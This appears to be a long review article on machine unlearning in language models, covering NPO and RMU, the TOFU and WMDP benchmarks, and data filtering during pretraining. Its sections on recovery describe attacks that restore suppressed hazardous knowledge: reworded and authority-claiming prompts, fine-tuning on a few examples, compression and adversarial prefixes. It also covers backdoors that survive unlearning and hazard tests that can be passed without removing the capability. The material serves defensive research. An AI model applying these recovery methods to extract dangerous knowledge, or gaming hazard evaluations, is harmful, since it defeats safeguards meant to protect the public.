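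Both the mathematics and the computation are hard to extend to language models. A Newton step needs a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights, which comes to 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries for a model with 8 billion weights. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of a neural network's loss. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, lists several attempts to get around these problems with approximate Newton steps or noisy fine-tuning. But *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes checking its assumptions for transformers as the main remaining challenge, and *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (July 2026) still uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as its working example.

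### Approximate methods for language models

Most unlearning for language models therefore comes without a guarantee. The developer fine-tunes the finished model to minimize a loss with two parts,

L = L<sub>forget</sub> + λ · L<sub>retain</sub>.

The forget term pushes the model away from the unwanted material, the retain term penalizes changes to its behaviour on other text, and λ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

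Gradient ascent reverses training. The forget term is the log-probability of the forget text, log π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the continuation, so minimizing it makes the text less likely. But a log-probability has no lower limit. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) points out that gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point and can quickly damage the model's behaviour on everything else.

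If the model gives the next token in the text to be forgotten a probability of p, the gradient pushes on that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This push fades in ordinary training as p approaches 1, but gradient ascent lowers p, so the push grows from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.999 when p is 0.001. It is therefore strongest after the model has stopped producing the text. Since the same weights also store grammar and unrelated facts, continuing to push can reduce the model to nonsense.

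Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. It compares the model with its original version, using r = log[π(y | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y | x)], where π<sub>0</sub> is the probability under the original. Its forget term is the average over the forget set of

−(2/β) · log σ(−βr),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−u</sup>) and β is a constant the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the same update as gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(βr). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 0. When the text has become about 22,000 times less likely (r = −10), the multiplier is 0.54, and at r = −50 it is only 0.013.

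NPO's update depends on the length of the text. A 100-token passage reaches r = −50 when each token's probability has fallen by about 39%. For a 1,000-token passage, a fall of 5% per token is enough, so NPO may stop unlearning a long passage while the model can still predict most of it. A variant, SimNPO, corrects this by averaging over the tokens and dropping the comparison with the original model.

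Di Gennaro and colleagues propose another stopping rule, based on whether the forgotten token is still clearly the most likely one at each position. If its probability is at most ρ in at least a share 1 − α of a passage's T positions, the chance of reproducing the whole passage from that prompt is at most ρ<sup>(1−α)T</sup>. For a 50-token passage with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that is 0.5<sup>45</sup>, or about 3 in 100 trillion. The bound covers only exact reproduction, not paraphrases.

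Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, interferes with the model's internal calculations instead of its output probabilities. As a model reads text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to work out the answer. RMU picks one layer and minimizes

‖h(x<sub>forget</sub>) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x<sub>retain</sub>) − h<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>retain</sub>)‖²,

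averaged over the tokens. Here h is the activation in the model being changed, h<sub>0</sub> is the activation in the original, u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c and α are constants. The first term drives the activations for hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so later layers receive noise. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Only the weights in a few layers change.

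### When there is a model to compare with

Researchers can still test an approximate method against retraining if retraining takes little enough compute. Liu describes a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which entrants had to remove some photographs of faces from a small network. The organizers compared 512 unlearned models from each entrant with 512 models retrained without the photographs. On their scale, retraining scored about 0.19. The winning method scored 0.12, well short of retraining even though the network was small and the forget set was listed exactly, and gradient ascent scored 0.06.

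TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, allows the same comparison for language models. It consists of questions and answers about invented people. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then use an unlearning method to remove, say, 10%. They also fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on only the other 90%, as a reference. The reference model cannot have learned anything about the people left out, because they appear in no other text.

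*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) explains how TOFU scores the result. For each question about the forget set, researchers calculate the probability of the correct answer relative to that of several wrong ones. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in the unlearned model and the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a person's true birthplace about the same probability as the wrong ones, so the ratio is near 1. An unlearned model that gives the true birthplace a thousandth of the probability of the others would almost never reveal it, but it would fail the test, because such a low probability for one answer shows that the model once learned it.

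Many studies don't compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. They only check that the unlearned model no longer gives the right answer. Yoon and colleagues criticize this practice because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A retrained model, by contrast, would sometimes guess correctly.

### Removing a capability

There is no such reference for hazardous knowledge. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark together with RMU. It has over 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, chosen to indicate whether a model has knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Unlearning succeeds if the model's score on these questions falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, while its scores on general tests stay the same.

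RMU came close to that in 2024. In Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, it lowered the biology score from about 64% to 31% and the cybersecurity score from 44% to 28%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58% to 57%. These results made RMU the usual baseline for later methods, but they do not show whether it removed the knowledge or only made it inaccessible.

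To build a reference model for WMDP, a developer would have to retrain the model without the documents that taught it the hazardous material, and nobody knows which documents those are. RMU's forget text doesn't identify them, because it is a collection of papers and code chosen by topic. A retrained model would also still be dangerous if it could work out the answers from ordinary biology, even though it would count as perfectly unlearned.

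Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model on another company's AI-written solutions to mathematics problems without permission. If the model has to unlearn those solutions, it must lose whatever general skill at mathematics it gained from them, even though the skill is useful and harmless. Teaching the model to refuse those problems is not enough.

Some privacy requests don't identify a forget set either. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT had generated a claim that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026) explains that the claim was false. There may therefore be no document containing it for OpenAI to delete.

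The two aims coincide when training data is poisoned. The forget set is the poisoned examples, and a model retrained without them would lack the backdoor, as safety requires. Unlearning should therefore do well here. But Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the planted behaviour survived in many cases, even though existing methods had the full set of poisoned examples. Developers who discover poisoned data would also rarely be sure they had found all of it.

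### What the model should do instead

Without a reference for comparison, it is unclear how an unlearned model should respond to questions about the missing subject. Liu asks what a language model should say Joe Biden is, if not a politician. It might say it doesn't know, name another profession or produce gibberish, and the request to forget doesn't specify which. Two unlearning methods that lead to different responses can therefore get very different scores without either being wrong.

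It is also unclear how much an unlearning request covers. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A user could work out the forgotten fact from that statement, but to prevent this the developer has to remove more than was requested and decide where to stop.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, April 2026) avoids both problems by specifying only what to keep. The method has the model generate text on its own, as a sample of all its knowledge, and trains it to give every possible next token the same probability in those contexts. At the same time, it trains the model normally on a chosen subject, such as medicine. Outside that subject, the model's predictions become nearly uniform. A separate check detects this and returns a refusal that the developer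 has set in advance.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B when medicine is the subject the model is meant to keep. The attack columns give the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, first when they were asked as plain questions and then when they were placed inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Version of the model | Medical questions correct | Plain attacks | Jailbreaks |
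|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| Fine-tuned on medicine only | 45.0 | 9.0 | 60.3 |
| Also trained to prefer safe answers (DPO) | 50.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Also unlearned 40,000 harmful examples | 47.0 | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| Exclusive unlearning | 44.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Unlearning a list of harmful examples stopped the model from answering harmful questions asked plainly, but didn't stop jailbreaks, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid certain wordings. Exclusive unlearning stopped nearly all of both. Preference training did almost as well on this model and preserved more medical skill, but on the larger OLMo 2 7B, 28.6% of jailbreaks succeeded after preference training, compared with 0.3% after exclusive unlearning.

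Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit general-purpose assistants, because it removes harmless abilities along with harmful ones. It also cannot separate good from bad within the subject it keeps. The harmful requests came from general collections, so the results are little evidence of how a model that has kept its medical knowledge would respond to a request for help with a pathogen. This is less of a worry for a narrow product such as a mathematics tutor.

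### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling most of this work unlearning. They would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, and would judge success against retraining. By that standard, NPO is suppression, since it makes certain outputs less likely, and RMU is obfuscation, since it scrambles the model's internal representation of a subject. Training a model to say "I don't know" is refusal. They do not consider these methods useless, but they object that papers often claim deletion in the introduction and then measure only whether the model still outputs the information.

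There is a good case for using the word "unlearning" more broadly. Liu distinguishes requests to withdraw data, which may require a guarantee or even proof, from attempts to correct a model, where a method can be useful without either. Companies already rely on tests to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. For safety, the concern is whether a user can obtain instructions for a weapon, regardless of which documents they came from. Methods for correcting a model also work for developers without access to the original training data. The broad usage is already common, so new terms might only add to the confusion.

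*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey from September, keeps "unlearning" as a broad term but says that any request that does not identify training data must state its target and what to compare the result with. Yoon and colleagues could similarly accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each label is tied to a particular guarantee.

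The choice of the word "unlearning" matters most outside research. A regulator who hears that a company has unlearned someone's records will probably assume that the records no longer affect the model. If the company used negative preference optimization (NPO), it can show only that the model has become less likely to repeat them.

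## Whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered

A model can become less likely to repeat a fact while the fact stays in its weights. Suppose a model has learned that an invented author's father was a florist. Removing the fact would leave nothing in the weights that favours "florist" over any other job. Suppressing it would keep the link between the author and the florist but change something else so that the model no longer gives the answer. Asking the model directly doesn't reveal which has happened, because it fails to answer either way.

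The difference is how much effort it takes to recover the answer. A model that never learned the father's job can only guess it or learn it from someone. If new wording or a little training on another subject reliably produces the answer, the model probably kept it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) argues that benchmarks of direct, isolated questions may therefore greatly overestimate how much a model has forgotten. Researchers look for suppressed knowledge by rewording questions, examining the model's internal activity, compressing its weights and training it further.

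### Rewording the question

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared six unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 3B in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, published the paper in August and summarized it in November in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. Four of the methods fine-tune the model: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible wrong answers. The other two add material to the prompt without changing the weights.

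The standard measure on TOFU is forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means the test detected no difference. When the model had to forget two authors, SimNPO scored 0.999 and the two prompt-based methods scored 0.266 and 0.405. With 20 authors to forget, the prompt-based methods fell to 0.001 and 0.006. Part of that drop may be due to the larger sample, since a test on 400 questions can detect smaller differences than a test on 40.

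Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four fine-tuned models with the 40 questions about the two forgotten authors. A second language model turned each question into eight kinds of prompt and rewrote the ones that failed. The prompts included claims of authority, role-play, multiple-choice questions and text to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

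| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded 45% to 70% of the time, while prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions succeeded 82.5% to 90% of the time. Plain translations into seven languages recovered only 2.95% of the answers. That figure may be too low because it is based on word overlap, and a correct answer in Arabic shares few words with an English one.

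The success rates in the table are probably too high as measures of retained knowledge. For example, the SimNPO model's reply that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist scored 0.739, though the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the scoring on only seven. The study also gives no success rate for a model that was never trained on the authors, which would guess some answers correctly. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name.

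Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his style. Some of the knowledge had clearly survived, although we can't tell from the study how much.

### Looking inside the model and compressing it

Researchers can also test for unlearned knowledge without questioning the model, by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that many unlearning methods seem to work mainly because the model's last layer no longer matches the features it receives. The features still separate the forgotten classes. An image model that has unlearned cats might still represent them differently from dogs, even though it no longer labels them correctly. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than a recovered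 sentence, because a model that never saw a picture labelled "cat" might also separate the two by their ears and fur.

Another test checks whether unlearning is only a kind of refusal. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If the unlearned model is only refusing, removing that direction would bring the answers back. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports trying this on several models. The experiment worked properly on only one, a variant of RMU, and its score on hazardous biology questions did not recover. The data ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. That model was therefore not merely refusing, though it may have suppressed the knowledge in some other way.

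Compression can undo unlearning by accident. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Suppose the nearest permitted values are 0.4 and 0.5, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so compression erases the change. Another LessWrong post, *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, describes a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 4-bit compression restored a substantial part of the unlearned knowledge. A developer who tests the full model but distributes a compressed one could release knowledge that the tests missed.

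### Training the model further

Unlearned knowledge can return after a little further training, an effect called relearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous capabilities, and so did removing certain directions from the activations. Jailbreaks that earlier work had reported as ineffective also succeeded once the researchers adapted them.

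The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on five harmless examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%. Five such examples can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so RMU must have left most of that knowledge in the model. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning may have little advantage over ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

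*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a stricter version of this test. The attacker trains the model on some of the unlearned facts, and the model is then tested on others, chosen so that the first group reveals as little as possible about the second. This training restored about 88% of the original accuracy. Deeb and Roger also found that a model that had unlearned the answers to business questions could recover them after training on subjects such as chemistry.

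### Why harmless training brings knowledge back

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that when harmless training restores unlearned knowledge, the form of the training sentences matters more than their topic. The usual explanation had been a shared topic. For example, a passage about Harry Potter's birthday might revive unlearned text from the novels. They point out that an earlier benchmark had compared training sets of different sizes, so some sets got more training steps than others. When they gave each set the same number of steps and recorded its best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For the Harry Potter novels, even "lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about the characters.

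In their main experiment, they made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten of the invented authors in TOFU, then asked for each author's full name, given details such as a date and place of birth. They retrained the model on one of two sets of harmless questions. The first set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set restored no names, while the second brought names back after a few updates.

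This is surprising because only the first set contained the missing names. The model can't have learned a name like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from the second set, so the name must still have been in the weights. The answers all begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the loss more on this phrase than on the name after it. The model had mostly unlearned how to begin the sentence. Training on other authors' names restored the beginning, and the model then completed the sentence with the forgotten name.

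The researchers prevented this by rewording the forget set before unlearning, so its questions no longer shared a form. After 50 steps of unlearning, no names returned. The reworded set also did less damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors. Its average score on them was 0.31 instead of 0.16, though both are low for a model trained on those authors. However, TOFU's questions are unusually repetitive, and sentence form may matter less for hazardous knowledge, which appears in many kinds of documents.

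### Methods that resist relearning

Two studies from 2026 offer a more general explanation of relearning and methods to resist it. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In biology text, the high-variance directions carry what many passages share, such as common words and the general subject of viruses, while low-variance directions are more likely to carry details, such as the name of one virus strain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations in the high-variance directions, and that further training often reverses more than 90% of that change.

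Their simplified theory predicts that T steps of further training reverse a share of about

1 − e<sup>−cσ²T</sup>

of the change in a given direction, where σ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time training has reversed 99% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% in the second. Unlearning should therefore last longer if it changes the low-variance directions.

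Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves the high-variance directions out of the unlearning loss. They combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes those directions from each update to the weights. They tested both on top of MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of some of the model's layers differ from the originals. The attacker trained on 80% of the unlearned facts, and the test covered the other 20%. The table gives scores on WMDP biology questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 64.0% before unlearning.

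| Method | After unlearning (%) | After further training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The full combination left the model near the level of guessing even after the attack. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. But most of the resistance came from CIR, which Sondej and Yang published in 2025. MCU alone lowered the score after the attack by 1.3 points, and adding MCU to CIR lowered that score by 3.3 points. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether their models resist jailbreaks or compression.

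Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) took a similar approach in *RepSelect* and tested more kinds of attack. RepSelect first trains a temporary add-on that draws out the unwanted behaviour. It then calculates the unlearning update and shrinks the part that lies in the strongest shared directions. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each token of the correct answer to held-out hazardous biology questions.

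| Attack | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Training on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Training on harmless biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Training on unrelated text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

RepSelect did better because it unlearned more before the attack. The strongest attack raised RepSelect's figure by 1.8 points and NPO's by only 1.1, but NPO had hardly unlearned anything. The researchers stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and NPO reached that limit early. When they allowed up to 30 times as much change, the other methods were still above 11% after the attack, so the strict limit does not explain their failure. Compression also erased most of NPO's small effect, shrinking the gap between NPO and the original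 model from 2.3 points to 0.7.

These results are limited evidence about safety. The team unlearned simple sentences restating the facts in just 95 test questions, not a whole field of knowledge. The gain was smaller when the model had to write its own answers. After the attack, those answers contained 16.9% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 28.3% without unlearning. RepSelect was also much less effective against harmful tendencies than against facts. After retraining, the probability per token of harmful replies about animal abuse was only 13% lower than without unlearning, though that compounds to a large reduction over a 50-token reply.

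Other researchers also need time to attack new methods. A third LessWrong post, *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, reports two ways to recover knowledge removed by LUNAR, a method that had looked robust even against attackers with access to the weights. Sondej and colleagues tested attacks that took account of how RepSelect works, and these recovered less knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the researchers designed the attacks themselves.

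### Tests that teach the answer

A test that fine-tunes a model can also add the knowledge it then detects. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had never encountered the benchmark's invented authors. Fine-tuning the model on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors improved its answers about the others, so it must have picked up patterns that run through the whole benchmark. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that it had kept the knowledge.

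Prompts can carry information too. In one attack, Łucki and colleagues searched for a 100-token string that makes the model answer when placed before a question. Each token is one of 32,000, so the string can hold about 1,500 bits. With the attack, the model answered roughly 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions correctly. Recording that many right answers takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain them.

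The string has room for the answers but may not contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers, but it also used the activations of the original model, which knew many of them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then used that model to search for another string. Placed before the questions, this string raised the score of the ordinary version of the small model from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have passed on some answers or only helped the model with the format, but either way the gain did not come from reversing unlearning.

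The answer format can also change the result. One unlearned model scored 53.9% under the attack when the researchers checked only which letter, A to D, the model gave the highest probability. It scored 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. Someone trying to build a weapon needs explanations, so the second score is a better measure of the actual danger.

This criticism casts doubt on particular numbers more than on the general finding. It can't explain how a model recovered full names that were not in its new training data, or reproduced a 27-word sentence. Feng and colleagues themselves treat the recovery after five examples as evidence of weak unlearning.

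The most important part of a fair test is a control, a model that never had the knowledge. The evaluator should run the same attack on both models and count only the difference between their scores. If the unlearned model reaches 60% and the control reaches 40%, only 20 points are evidence of hidden knowledge. TOFU makes this comparison easy. No exact control exists for hazardous knowledge, but a model pretrained on filtered data could serve as an approximate one.

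The attack should also add as little information as possible, and Feng and colleagues propose that researchers agree on and publish a limit for how much it can add. If the attack involves training, the training facts should reveal nothing about the test facts. The evaluator should try several answer formats, keep the attacker's best result from any point in the training, and test the model in the form people will use, including any compression.

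### How a dangerous model can pass a safety test

A model can pass a hazard test after unlearning and still have the hazardous capability. The RMU model scores 29.9% on the biology questions. If a model had never learned the material, an evaluator could reasonably conclude from that score that it knew little dangerous biology. After unlearning, the score shows only how the model responds to those questions in that form.

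The problem is worse if the developer builds the forget set from the test. In the RepSelect study, restating the benchmark's own questions was a sensible way to find out whether specific facts would return. But if a developer did the same before a safety evaluation, even with no intent to deceive, the model could fail every question on the benchmark and still know the neighbouring facts that the benchmark left out.

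Evaluators can protect themselves by asking whether the developer used unlearning and what the model scored before it. They should also keep some test questions private and try to recover the knowledge themselves, which usually requires access to the weights or at least permission to fine-tune. If the developer allows only ordinary questions, evaluators have to trust that unlearning removed the knowledge.

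### Knowledge with harmless uses

Even complete removal of the forget set would leave the problem of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild lost knowledge of chemical syntheses from the harmless facts that remain. They add that a model that has lost one way of making a toxic substance might work out another that uses different materials and that nobody has tested for.

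The alternative is to remove those harmless facts as well, which takes away useful knowledge. A security engineer needs to understand how an attack works to repair the flaw it exploits, and a vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus infects cells. The loss depends heavily on how aggressively the developer applies unlearning. When RMU's creators tested it, the model's MMLU score fell by about one point. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with a different model, unlearning biology with RMU lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%.

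A stable MMLU score does not rule out other damage. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for harmless questions that the original model could answer but the unlearned one could not. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the test questions. This figure does not describe the typical unlearned model, but it shows that standard benchmarks can miss large gaps.

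Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can interfere with other safeguards. In the LessWrong experiments on refusal, the original Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests, but after unlearning with a method called IDK-AP, it refused none. A developer could therefore make a model worse at biology questions but more willing to help with other harmful requests, and would miss the second effect by testing only on biology.

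### Removing the effects of poisoned data

Published results differ on how well unlearning removes the effects of poisoned data. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2024 to support their view that it can help, but in a later study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the planted behaviour often remained after unlearning.

It is also harder to test whether unlearning has removed a backdoor than whether it has removed hazardous knowledge. An evaluator can reword a question about a pathogen, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the model still responds to it. Even if the developer knows the trigger and the model no longer responds to it, unlearning may have only suppressed the backdoor. Later fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose might then bring it back without any further action by an attacker, much as harmless training restored the names of invented authors.

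A developer who has found the poisoned examples and saved earlier versions of the model can remove the backdoor more dependably by returning to a version from before the poisoned data and training again without it. This is expensive if the poisoned data was introduced early in pretraining but may be cheap if it was introduced during fine-tuning. Further training on clean text is another option, though in the experiments with German-switching models it weakened the backdoor only slowly. Approximate unlearning is most useful when retraining would cost too much, and even then the developer should assume the model may still be compromised.

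### Hosted models and public weights

The value of unlearning depends on what an attacker can do with the model. If a company keeps the weights private, most users can only send prompts. Suppression is useful then, because the company can combine it with filters, watch for repeated attempts to bypass it and correct the model when someone succeeds. The attacks on the invented authors faced no such filters, so their success rates would probably be lower against a commercial service. Suppression alone would still protect poorly against a patient user who rewords the question.

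Many companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which lets an attacker attempt a limited form of relearning. A company can reject training data about pathogens, but Yoon and colleagues point out that the company would struggle to recognize harmless text that has the same form as the unlearned material. Rejecting all such text would turn away legitimate customers. The company should therefore test the unlearned model again after each customer's fine-tuning, or at least keep its filters on the resulting model.

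Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model or limit the number of attempts to recover unlearned knowledge. An attacker can compress the model, edit its activations and train it on anything. Ordinary NPO or RMU offers little protection, because a few minutes of fine-tuning may undo it. RepSelect and the combination of CIR and MCU are much more promising, but the attackers in those tests trained on at most a few hundred short texts about the same facts. Even perfect unlearning can't stop an attacker with more time from teaching the model the missing material, and neither can private training.

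## Keeping harmful or private material out during training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. A developer can instead keep the model from acquiring that knowledge, either by removing text about the subject before pretraining or by controlling which weights that text can change. An attacker then has little hidden knowledge to recover and has to teach the model the subject.

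### Screening the documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented filter. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed text about biology relevant to weapons from a web corpus of about 410 million documents.

Running a classifier on every document takes a lot of compute, so the researchers began with a keyword screen. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and kept the 6,178 terms that were much less common in ordinary biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91.6% of the pretraining corpus, went straight into the training data.

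A small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, can then check the remaining 8.4%. It splits each document into chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is hazardous. The program removes a document if any chunk exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.0105, or about 1%. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

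Even a good filter misses many hazardous documents in a large corpus. Suppose a corpus has 4 billion documents and one in 1,000 is hazardous, for a total of 4 million. In tests, the keyword screen caught 98% of hazardous documents, so here it would miss 80,000. If the classifier recognizes 95% of the 3.92 million it receives, it would miss another 196,000. Together that is 276,000 documents, or roughly 340 million tokens at the average document length in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus. This is less than 0.01% of the text, but the percentage may understate the risk, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in experiments. Those 250 all taught one simple association, however, so they don't show how many varied papers a model needs to learn a field.

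False alarms are far more numerous. If the keyword screen flagged 8.4% of this imaginary corpus and the developer skipped the classifier, the screen would remove about 85 harmless documents for every hazardous one. The published precision is much higher, at 44%, but more than a third of the documents in that test were hazardous.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. They filtered one model's data with the keyword screen alone in both stages, and another's with the keyword screen in the first stage and both filters in the second. The table gives scores in percent, and guessing would score about 25 on each test.

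| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options not shown | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 55.8 |
| Keywords in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the second stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 55.8 |

Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability, but its score on hazardous biology questions fell to about chance when it had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The unfiltered model did not have much of this knowledge to begin with, because the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test.

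They also found that the full test is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all got the same 32% of the questions right from the answer options alone. The multiple-choice column leaves those questions out. On the full test, the model with keyword filtering in both stages scored 39.9% instead of about 35%, so an evaluator using it would have overestimated what the model knew.

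The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' hazard scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text.

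### Filtering single tokens

A history article may contain two sentences on how a drug works. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole article, and if it keeps the article, models can learn from even such short fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A small classifier labelled each token in context, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict.

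Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

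Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. Cloud and colleagues proposed a method called gradient routing in 2024 that tolerates more mistakes in finding it, by directing what the model learns from that text into a reserved set of weights. The developer later deletes those weights. In work with Anthropic, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025).

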